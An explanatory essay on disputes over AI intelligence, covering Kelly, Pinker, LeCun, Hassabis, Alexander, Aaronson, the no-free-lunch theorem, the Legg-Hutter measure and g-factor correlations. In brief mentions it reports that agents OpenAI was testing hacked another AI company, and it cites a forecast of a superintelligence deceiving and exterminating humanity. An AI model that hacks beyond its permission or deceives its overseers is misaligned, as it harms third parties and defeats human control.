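# How intelligent is AI, and can people reason about more capable AI? What public figures argue and what the evidence shows

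## What are public figures disputing when they argue about AI's intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people do with their minds, such as translating a document, writing a program or finding a proof. Scientists, writers and company heads have long disagreed about how intelligent AI is and how intelligent it could become. The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote one of the first rebuttals, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

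Public debate about AI's intelligence often mixes three claims. A person can accept any one of them and reject the other two. The first is that people overestimate today's AI. The second is that intelligence is not a single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The third is that nobody can reason usefully about an AI far more capable than its makers.

### The systems and the vocabulary

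Most of the argument is about large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers train these models on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer questions, reason through problems and carry out tasks. Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming jobs.

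Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, and the difference between "most" and "all" affects which systems qualify. The journalist Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, applied the term to systems as smart as people "at a wide array of tasks" and said the definition had been somewhat flexible. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported a stricter definition from Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Hassabis said AGI must have every cognitive capability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The same system could therefore be AGI by Sullivan's definition and fall well short of Hassabis's.

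Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of this word vary too. Kahn defines it as AI smarter than all humans combined, which is a much higher bar.

Someone who last looked at AI in late 2024 probably remembers chatbots that answered questions and wrote short pieces of code. The leading systems of December 2026 also work as agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, running programs and checking the results. A common measure of their progress is the length of software task that the best systems complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. According to the philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that length has doubled every three to four months since 2024, which multiplies it more than sixtyfold in two years. During 2026, AI systems found thousands of unknown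 security flaws in widely used software. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Mathematics changed fastest. According to De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, produced hundreds of smaller results in October and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Physical work lags behind, and there are still no general household robots or cars that drive themselves everywhere.

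### Three separate claims

Public figures who say AI is overestimated are claiming that current systems are less capable than their test scores, their makers or their fluent prose suggest. Researchers can test this claim directly by giving a system work to do and checking the result.

The single-scale view holds that minds can usefully be ranked as more or less intelligent along one dimension. The case against it is partly conceptual. No single achievement can refute that case, because a system might be superb at one task and hopeless at the next. Patterns across many systems and many tasks are more relevant.

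The claim that AI is unpredictable is about what people can know. In its strong form, the claim is that people can say nothing useful about what a far more capable AI would do. A milder form, called Vingean uncertainty, is that people might be able to predict that such an AI will reach its goal, even if they can't predict the steps it will take.

Marcus comes close to claiming only that people overestimate AI. He has criticised language models for years. When an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it amounted to AGI. He still thinks the word "superintelligence" is meaningful. In his reply to Coxon, he wrote that it is not yet true that machines are superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually". He also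 complained that people who predict extinction never explain carefully how a superintelligence would cause it. That complaint makes sense only if such an explanation is possible, so he does not believe in strong unpredictability.

The paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects ranking minds by a single quantity, while accepting that AI is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. It also draws lessons for how to test AI systems, which would be impossible if people couldn't reason about their behaviour at all.

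Public figures who call AI unpredictable without making either of the other two claims are harder to find. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, comes close. He finds AI's abilities impressive and thinks superintelligence is a coherent idea. The evening before the Riemann announcement, a dinner companion suggested to him that such a proof was still years off, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. The next day, in his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) asked how much longer anything people now take for granted will last. ("Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models, which he used as a joke.) His doubt is about what AI will achieve and when, which is different from doubt about how a superintelligence would behave. A person could hold both doubts without belittling today's systems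 or rejecting the idea of a scale of intelligence.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, rejects all three. He treats it as common sense that each generation of OpenAI's models is more intelligent than the one before. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), he expects this intelligence to pass the human level at some point, and says his argument needs nothing philosophically more dubious than that. He also co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast that gives a dated account of how a superintelligence might deceive and then exterminate humanity, so he evidently thinks people can reason about advanced AI to some extent.

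### Who else is arguing

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks that underlie today's AI. He thinks language models will never reach humanlike intelligence, but he does not doubt that machines can surpass people. In a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is itself quite specialised. He and several co-authors want to drop the term and aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence instead, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about the danger of extinction.

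Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is the best-known opponent of the view that intelligence is a single scale. He regards an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity "preposterous". He takes seriously only the specific dangers that particular systems create. On his site The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept and likens belief in a superhuman AI takeover to religion.

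Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, focuses on why the parties misunderstand each other. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) observes that people who build AI often see intelligence very differently from people who study it in humans and animals. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who moved from Berkeley to the French research institute Inria, sees AI as an economic and social phenomenon. When Cerf (2026) suggested in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that Jordan found the concept of superintelligence absurd, Jordan replied that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term, and harmful once it dominates public debate.

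Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology and work, states his position in the title *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, call AI a "normal technology" and compare it to electricity or the internet, which mattered enormously but took decades to change how people live. Williams counts Narayanan and Pinker among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving fast but doubt that it will remake the world within a few years. Critics of "the sceptics" often miss the difference between this view and the claim that the systems do not work.

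On the other side, Hassabis defends the idea of general intelligence, and in December 2025 he publicly called LeCun "just plain incorrect" for dismissing it. But Kahn quotes him in January 2026 as saying that AI systems at the time were "nowhere near" AGI, though he gave even odds of reaching it within the decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared LeCun's Turing Award and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is now one of the most prominent people warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

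Alexander has put the probability that AI will cause human extinction at between one in five and one in three, according to figures from his posts collected in Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit now concerned with such dangers, is more pessimistic. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. Yudkowsky saw the Riemann proof as a warning. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he compared it to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched partway to weapons grade.

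### Employers and money

Many of these people earn or have earned a living from the subject. Hassabis runs a company that sells language models. Hinton worked for Google until 2023. Aaronson took leave in 2022 to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which aims to build AI that learns from video how the physical world behaves. His company gains if investors believe that language models are a dead end, while OpenAI and Anthropic gain if investors believe the reverse. Marcus and Alexander write newsletters for subscribers, and Pinker, Yudkowsky and several others sell books.

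The sceptics disagree about whether, and how, warnings of extinction serve AI companies' financial interests. Marcus thinks the warnings have made the leading companies richer, because each new one brings in more venture capital. Jordan suspects the companies of preparing an excuse, so that managers who miss a financial target can tell shareholders they were busy saving humanity. LeCun told Forlini that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". There is also some evidence that the fear is sincere. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still employed at Anthropic, wrote in September that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill everyone, and put his own estimate above 10% within a decade. Hassabis's "nowhere near" is also hard to explain simply as salesmanship. Financial interests are a reason to check an argument more closely, but here they predict people's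 positions rather poorly.

### What counts as intelligence

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on what AI can do, because people use "intelligence" to mean different things.

Many definitions of intelligence describe what a system achieves and leave open what happens inside it. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on Aaronson's blog, Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He argued that the goal matters because a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team that wants to win is stupid for a team that wants to lose. Hassabis also defines AGI by what a system can achieve, and his definition covers a very long list of achievements.

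Other people care mainly about how a system gets its results. LeCun holds that an agent needs a "world model", an internal picture that lets it predict the consequences of its own actions and so make plans. In his view, a language model that passes the bar exam without one has not shown the ability that matters. Pinker leans this way too, despite his definition. He objected in 2022 that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had no way to represent what a speaker intends, however good its sentences were.

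In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, proposed a further criterion by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system turns limited experience and prior knowledge into competence at new tasks. He argued that skill alone reveals little, because developers can achieve it at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A comparison Pinker made in 2022 illustrates the difference between skill and learning efficiency. GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, which he equated to 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak pretty well after three years. GPT-3 already wrote better prose than a three-year-old, but the child had learned several thousand times more efficiently.

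Different measures of intelligence give very different verdicts on Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the measure is achievement at chess, it was more intelligent than Kasparov. Its process, searching through vast numbers of positions, was quite unlike a grandmaster's. It would score very low on Chollet's measure, because its engineers supplied most of its skill and it could not learn a second game.

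Aaronson noticed something similar about the quarrel over GPT-3. In his telling, both sides agreed that the model was mind-boggling and that it was only a text predictor, but they disagreed about which point to emphasize. The substantive disagreement he found was over whether there is any coherent concept of general intelligence, or of superintelligence. Pinker's answer was a strong no, while Aaronson's was a qualified yes. Aaronson admitted that he could not define the term, but he held that there are things an AI could do that would plainly qualify.

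## Is there one scale on which a machine could be smarter than people?

Kevin Kelly made a similar case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium five years before Pinker gave Aaronson his strong no. Audiences kept asking Kelly whether computers would become so much smarter than people that humanity would die out. He thought this prediction rested on five assumptions that nobody had evidence for, and he countered each one. He argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, that people do not have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either, and that cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials. He also argued that no dimension of intelligence is infinite and that intelligence is only one of the things progress depends on.

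### Kelly's case against the ladder

Kelly blames the single-scale view on a familiar graph that puts a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end, as if intelligence were like loudness in decibels. He compares this view to the old idea of evolution as a ladder. Biologists now prefer a branching disc with every living species on the rim, because a cockroach's line of ancestors is as long as a person's. Kelly says there is no scientific evidence for any correct order of intelligence among eight animals he names, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and calculators already beat everyone at arithmetic. Kelly would rather call such minds alien than smarter, and he points out that people learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird uses.

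The evolutionary part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Cheetahs and tortoises have equally long ancestries and very different top speeds, so an equal amount of evolution does not imply equal ability. The squirrel example is better evidence, because it rules out any ranking on which people beat squirrels at every mental task.

But "intelligence has many dimensions" does not imply that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and Kelly gives little argument for that step. His own list of imaginable minds that would be superior to ours in some way begins with a counterexample, a mind like a human mind that answers faster. If a machine could do everything a person can do, only faster, most people would call it smarter, however many dimensions they thought intelligence had. Kelly's real defence is a prediction that no single machine will be better than people at everything they do. He notes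 that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. That observation is reasonable, but it concerns what engineers have managed to build, and his prediction makes sense only if "better at everything" means something.

His second claim relies on an engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs adequately and none of them well. The maxim holds between designs with the same resources, but much less well when one design has far more. A current phone takes better pictures than a dedicated digital camera from 2000, and it is also a map and a telephone. How well the maxim applies to AI depends on how quickly the resources behind AI grow.

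The third claim is about the theory of computation. Any general-purpose computer can in principle carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time, so some people conclude that silicon could host a human mind. Kelly replies that real machines have limited memory and time, so the material matters, and a truly humanlike mind would probably need something like living tissue. If he is right, AI will think unlike people, which he regards as its main attraction, but it could still think better than they do.

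Kelly observes that temperature, space and speed are all finite, and asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. But a superintelligence could exist on a finite scale if the maximum were some distance above us, and Kelly gives no reason for putting it at our level. He also wrote that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially while its performance was not, which was a fair assessment in 2017. Since then, as Williams describes, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled many times, although task length measures useful work and only indirectly measures intelligence.

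Kelly's fifth claim has held up best. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough thinking will solve any problem. Nobody can find out how a cell ages by thinking alone, because the experiments run at the cell's pace, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. This is a good argument against expecting a cure for cancer the week after a superintelligence appears. It has less to do with whether one mind can be smarter than another, since two researchers waiting on the same experiment can differ greatly in what they learn from it, and mathematicians can work without a laboratory.

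Kelly ended by saying he could be wrong. He put the chance of a superhuman AI takeover above zero, compared it to an asteroid strike, and supported work on making AI friendly.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Yann LeCun argues against the idea of a scale by denying that human intelligence is general. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because the phrase is meant to describe human intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to us. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his main example was chess. He said "we suck" at it because good play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, which human memory is too small to hold.

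In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues extend the example to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. They say Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do effortlessly, such as walking, are hard for computers, while chess is comparatively easy. Their explanation is that evolution built people to survive in the physical world, and people mistake the range of tasks they evolved to do for the range of all tasks.

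LeCun also gave a mathematical version years earlier in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He counted the possible yes-or-no questions about a set of inputs. For example, three on-off switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings. Each question amounts to a rule that gives a yes or no for every setting, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, such as "yes if all three are on" and "yes if an odd number are on". In general, n switches have 2^n settings and allow 2^(2^n) rules, so five switches already allow more than four billion.

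LeCun applies this to the optic nerve, which connects one eye to the brain and has about a million fibres. He treats each fibre as on or off, which gives 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of rules for sorting those patterns into yes and no is 2 raised to the power of the number of patterns. (In the transcript he gives the number of patterns as the number of rules. The correct figure is vastly larger and supports his argument more strongly.) He says that the visual part of the brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules.

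A rough calculation supports him. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. If describing each one took a hundred bits, a full description would take 10^16 bits, and there could be at most 2^(10^16) different brains. Even if each brain computed a different rule, all possible human brains would cover only 2^(10^16) of the 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. The first exponent has 17 digits and the second has 301,030, so the share of rules that people can compute is practically zero.

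The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every physical object. The share of rules computed would also be practically zero for a data centre with a billion times the brain's storage, and for any AI that anyone could build. By this standard nothing is general, so the count can't be used to judge whether one system is more general than another. Almost all of the missing rules are also arbitrary tables of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn.

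LeCun replies to that last point that people can't imagine the tasks that lie outside their comprehension. He compares the situation to a box of gas. Physicists describe the gas with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and call the rest of the information about its molecules entropy, or heat. The molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that people are not wired to perceive. He may be right. If so, a mind with different wiring could find the structure, and there is a lot of room above human ability. His argument therefore counts against Kelly's suggestion that people might already be at the maximum.

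In the same interview, LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random but fixed order. He says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mostly connects cells that are close together and relies on neighbouring points in the world arriving at neighbouring cells. This illustrates well how specialised the brain is. Yet the scrambling destroys no information. Fibres that carry neighbouring points would still tend to fire together, so a learner with enough long-range connections could work out the original layout and see perfectly well, though it would probably need more experience. That learner would be more general than the visual cortex in the ordinary sense of the word.

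Hassabis wrote on the social network X, in response to the podcast, that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and he called brains "extremely general". He conceded that any practical system has to specialise somewhat in what it is learning, but his point was about what a brain could learn in principle. He described both the brain and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He also used the chess example as evidence of how general brains are. Carlsen has limited memory and limited time to choose a move, but people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

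Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that they were not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, because they think people have neither. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both standards are poor tools for comparing minds, because nothing meets LeCun's and even a home computer from the 1980s meets Hassabis's. Given enough memory and time, that computer could also run any program, but nobody thinks it was as intelligent as Carlsen. People usually want to know how much a system can learn to do with the time, memory and data it actually has. The two men are closer on this than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that finite systems must specialise, and LeCun's paper praises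 humans for learning a wide range of skills quickly. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether "general" is a good word for this ability.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think the word is harmful because it encourages engineers to imitate people. They sort existing definitions of AGI by how wide a range of tasks the AI must handle, and by whether it must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. One version of Hassabis's definition covers "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They reject it as inconsistent, arguing that a list of human mental tasks is not general and leaves out physical ones.

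Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They admit that they leave it to others to define which tasks count as useful.

A system that met this definition could learn to beat people at everything people do, so LeCun's scepticism about generality does not imply a modest future for AI. The definition is very close to what others mean by superintelligence, and in some respects more demanding. Measuring intelligence by speed of learning still involves many dimensions, because a system might learn languages quickly and juggling slowly, and somebody would have to decide how much each skill counts.

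The paper's more distinctive claim is that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones. Its example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins. The authors doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. They note that training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

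Later events count against a simple version of this view. Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, belongs to a family of general-purpose models that also write software and answer letters. Alexander notes that the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was one step beyond GPT-6. Goldfeder and colleagues can account for these cases, since they allow that a broad system can match the specialists if it develops specialised parts and sends each problem to the right one. Large models may well work this way. But in allowing this, they concede most of their case, because a person using or competing with such a system faces one machine that is good at many things.

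### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

Part of the paper's argument relies on a theorem that Hassabis also accepts. In 1997 the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem. They called this "no free lunch", and a similar theorem holds for learning from examples.

The example of the three switches shows why. Suppose someone secretly picks one of the 256 rules, and a learner sees the correct answer for seven of the eight settings and must guess the eighth. Two rules fit those seven answers, and they give opposite answers for the eighth setting. If every rule was equally likely to be picked, the learner has a 50% chance of being right, whatever its method. The chance is the same for any unseen setting if the learner has seen fewer answers, because half of the rules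 that fit those answers give yes for that setting and half give no.

The theorem's conclusion depends on treating all rules as equally likely, and nearly all the possible rules for a million inputs have no pattern. The world people live in has many stable patterns. Objects persist from one moment to the next, neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar colours, and the laws of physics were the same last week. A learner that relies on simple, stable patterns will do well here. It would do badly in worlds where the past is systematically misleading, and the theorem's average gives those worlds as much weight as ours. By that average, people predict no better than a coin toss. They plainly do better, so the average is a poor guide to the problems they face.

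Goldfeder and colleagues are right to draw a weaker conclusion, that no learner can succeed without some assumptions about the class of problem. But those assumptions can be very broad. A preference for simple explanations helps with both grammar and planetary orbits, and a learner that assumes nothing narrower might still learn most of what people care about.

The paper also restates the theorem in terms of energy, saying that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets nothing. This is a separate argument, because energy does not appear in the theorem. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others. But children who learn to read get better at most of their school subjects, and the paper says that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

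### Pinker's mechanisms

In his first exchange with Aaronson, in June 2022, Steven Pinker doubted that larger versions of GPT-3 would be approaching AGI, "whatever that is". Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin then noted that Pinker had long defended the g factor, which summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. If g measures something real, she asked, why wouldn't it make sense to imagine a mind with much more of it than any human has had? Aaronson passed her question to Pinker and published his answer in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had discussed the same question in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

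Pinker answered that g is real, useful for studying differences between people, and "completely irrelevant to AI". He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars, or to the total score in a pentathlon. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems, and good swimmers are on average better at fencing, but these correlations don't explain how an engine or a body works, and nobody can design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating the rating. He added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it had existed since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and old AI programs could do well on vocabulary questions and analogies, but none of those programs could drive a car or find a cure for cancer.

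This is a strong answer to Constantin. Digit recall is informative about a person because it correlates with other abilities among people, but it didn't in programs from the 1970s. Extrapolating IQ to machines assumes that such correlations carry over, and Pinker was right that they didn't carry over to those programs. Researchers can measure whether they hold among modern AI systems.

Pinker also compared intelligence to superpowers. Anyone can define a superpower as flight plus X-ray vision plus great strength, and anyone would recognise Superman if they met him, but that doesn't mean there is a single physiology called "superpower" that engineers could scale up from steroids. Machines do fly and see X-rays, but they use a different technology for each. Pinker wanted to discuss AI in the same way, as particular methods with particular strengths, and thought it was unproductive to combine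 them into one variable called intelligence.

Aaronson replied that Pinker had changed his position. By a coherent idea, Aaronson meant one that people could recognise an instance of. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, though physically impossible, while a square circle is not. If Pinker now agreed that people would recognise a superintelligence when they saw one, the dispute was about whether anyone could build it. Aaronson suggested a test case, a being as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He saw no reason why such a being would be impossible. The width of the birth canal and the energy a brain consumes limited the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected for skill at algebraic number theory. These facts are the best available answer to Kelly's question about why human intelligence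 couldn't be the maximum.

Pinker was not persuaded, and said he called superintelligence incoherent because it corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and is "a projection of our own unconstrained imagination". Aaronson responded by imagining a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult sums, and asks why anyone would expect one invention to do such different things. The general-purpose computer does all of them. Its success shows that one mechanism can produce many unrelated abilities, though it doesn't prove that intelligence will turn out the same way.

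Pinker then argued that machines might never surpass people at "everything". People in the 1960s expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which never arrived because they would have been hard to make and not much use. He noted that driving alone had proved hard, and he saw no economic reason to duplicate a whole human being. Aaronson thought most of this was about timing. He wrote that the sceptic's warnings would have been sensible advice to engineers at the start of a century of work on computers, but wrong as an argument that the finished machine was incoherent.

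Another difficulty for Pinker's argument is that a mechanism can be good at some problems and not others, as he says, and still be good at a very large number of them. His own list of mechanisms includes error back-propagation, the procedure engineers use to adjust a neural network's internal settings to reduce its mistakes. They have used it to train systems for translation, programming and predicting protein shapes.

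The argument resumed in September 2026, when Pinker replied to Alexander's challenge to a public debate. In the passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals through dull and smart humans to an AI with "perfect omniscience". Pinker instead sees intelligent systems as mechanisms, and he adds that any such system is limited by its need for knowledge that only observation and experiment can provide. This is close to Kelly's complaint about thinkism.

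Alexander replied in October that, as a matter of common sense, each GPT model is more intelligent than the last. He expects progress to level off eventually but knows of no good argument that this will happen just below human ability. He also suggested that the g factor may not be unique to humans, pointing to correlations between different mental abilities in rats, across animal species and across generations of AI models.

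Alexander's argument doesn't depend on omniscience, so Pinker's description of his opponents doesn't fit Alexander. But Alexander moves too quickly from ranking AI models against each other to ranking them against people. Successive GPT models are easy to rank because they resemble one another, and a new one usually improves on its predecessor at almost everything. People have a different mix of strengths. An AI might pass them at mathematics years before it passes them at housework, in which case there would be no single moment when it exceeded human intelligence. Pinker's view predicts this kind of staggered overtaking, which is roughly what has happened so far, but it gives no reason why the overtaking should stop.

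Pinker returned to the subject at length in November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) judged the quarrel. Robbins gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir", and took off half a point for taking fifty pages to say it. Robbins also asked "Smarter at what?" in reply to Alexander's fear of a machine significantly smarter than humans.

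### Smarter without a single number

Answering that question does not require a single scale. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. The table gives invented scores, out of 100, for a person and two machines.

| | Proving theorems | Translating | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 20 |
| Machine B | 95 | 95 | 92 |

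Machine B dominates the person because it scores higher on all three tasks. It also dominates Machine A, which it equals at theorems and beats at the other two. B is therefore the most capable of the three, however much laundry matters compared with mathematics. This would be true even if, as Pinker could argue, B used three unrelated mechanisms rather than a single general intelligence. So "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even though intelligence has many dimensions.

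Neither Machine A nor the person dominates the other, because A is far better at two tasks and far worse at the third. If all three tasks count equally, A's average is about 68 and the person's is 60. If laundry counts for 60% of the total and the other tasks for 20% each, A gets 49 and the person gets 72. Both weightings are legitimate, so there is no definite answer to which of the two is smarter unless we say what for. Kelly and Pinker are right about cases like this one. Today's AI systems are much like Machine A, since they surpass nearly everyone at some mental work but can't do housework.

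Dominance also depends on the list of tasks. People no longer dominate squirrels if the list includes remembering where several thousand acorns are, and hardly anything dominates anything else if the list is long enough. In practice, people shorten the list. Aaronson asked Pinker what happens when machines can do "everything important that we can do", and Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the non-human tasks in their definition to useful ones. Such restrictions are sensible, but two people can disagree about whether an AI is smarter than humans just because only one of them counts physical work.

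### An attempt at one number

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to score any possible agent on one scale. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be anything that gives rewards and that a computer could in principle run, from a coin-guessing game to a simulated city. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, a measure of its complexity. Σ means adding up the products over all such environments. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one millionth. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

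The formula avoids the "no free lunch" problem by giving simple environments much more weight than complex ones, so an agent that looks for simple patterns scores higher than one that guesses at random. It also satisfies dominance. Because every environment has some positive weight, an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one must get a higher total.

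For pairs like Machine A and the person, however, the order depends on the weights, which someone has to choose. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment and counts heavily, while in another language it takes a long program and counts for little. Switching languages changes program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of just 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. The preference for simplicity is also debatable, because running a hospital is so complex that it would count for almost nothing next to guessing games. Pentathlon officials face a smaller version of this problem when they decide how many points a fast swim is worth compared with a good round of shooting.

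Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning their definition into a workable test would mean overcoming practical challenges. Goldfeder and colleagues go further, arguing that the definition is infeasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. That would be a fair objection to an engineering goal, but it is a weaker objection to a measure, because a scale can extend beyond any score a real system could reach.

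The choice of weights matters less when systems that do well on one task usually do well on the others. One system would then often beat another on every task, and most reasonable weightings would rank the systems in about the same order. If scores on different tasks were completely unrelated, then with 20 tasks, one system would beat the other on every task in only about one pair out of every 500,000, and nearly every claim that one mind is smarter than another would depend on the weights chosen.

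## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together?

The abilities of AI systems do rise and fall together on the tests that researchers usually give to language models. Scores on a typical pair of benchmarks have a correlation of about 0.7. A correlation of 0 means that a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall exactly together. Higher correlations make it much more common for one system to beat another at everything. If 20 tasks are unrelated, one system almost never beats another on all of them. If every two tasks correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, this happens in about one in ten pairs of systems, and at 0.73 it happens in more than one in four. So "smarter" often has a definite meaning when people compare two AI systems. It is less clear what produces the correlations, or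 whether they help anyone compare AI with people.

### The g factor in people and other animals

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported the positive correlations that g summarises and proposed that a general ability caused them. Psychologists have found the same pattern many times since. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and say that a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in scores.

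Such percentages come from factor analysis and related methods. Suppose a thousand people take ten tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.7. A statistician first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 10. She then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the ten scores that spreads people out the most when the squared weights must add up to 1. Here all ten tests get the same weight, and the component has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, because each test adds its own variance of 1 and an overlap of 0.7 with each of the nine others. The first component accounts for 7.3/10, or 73%, of the total variance, and the other nine account for 3% each. If the tests were unrelated, each of the ten components would account for 10%.

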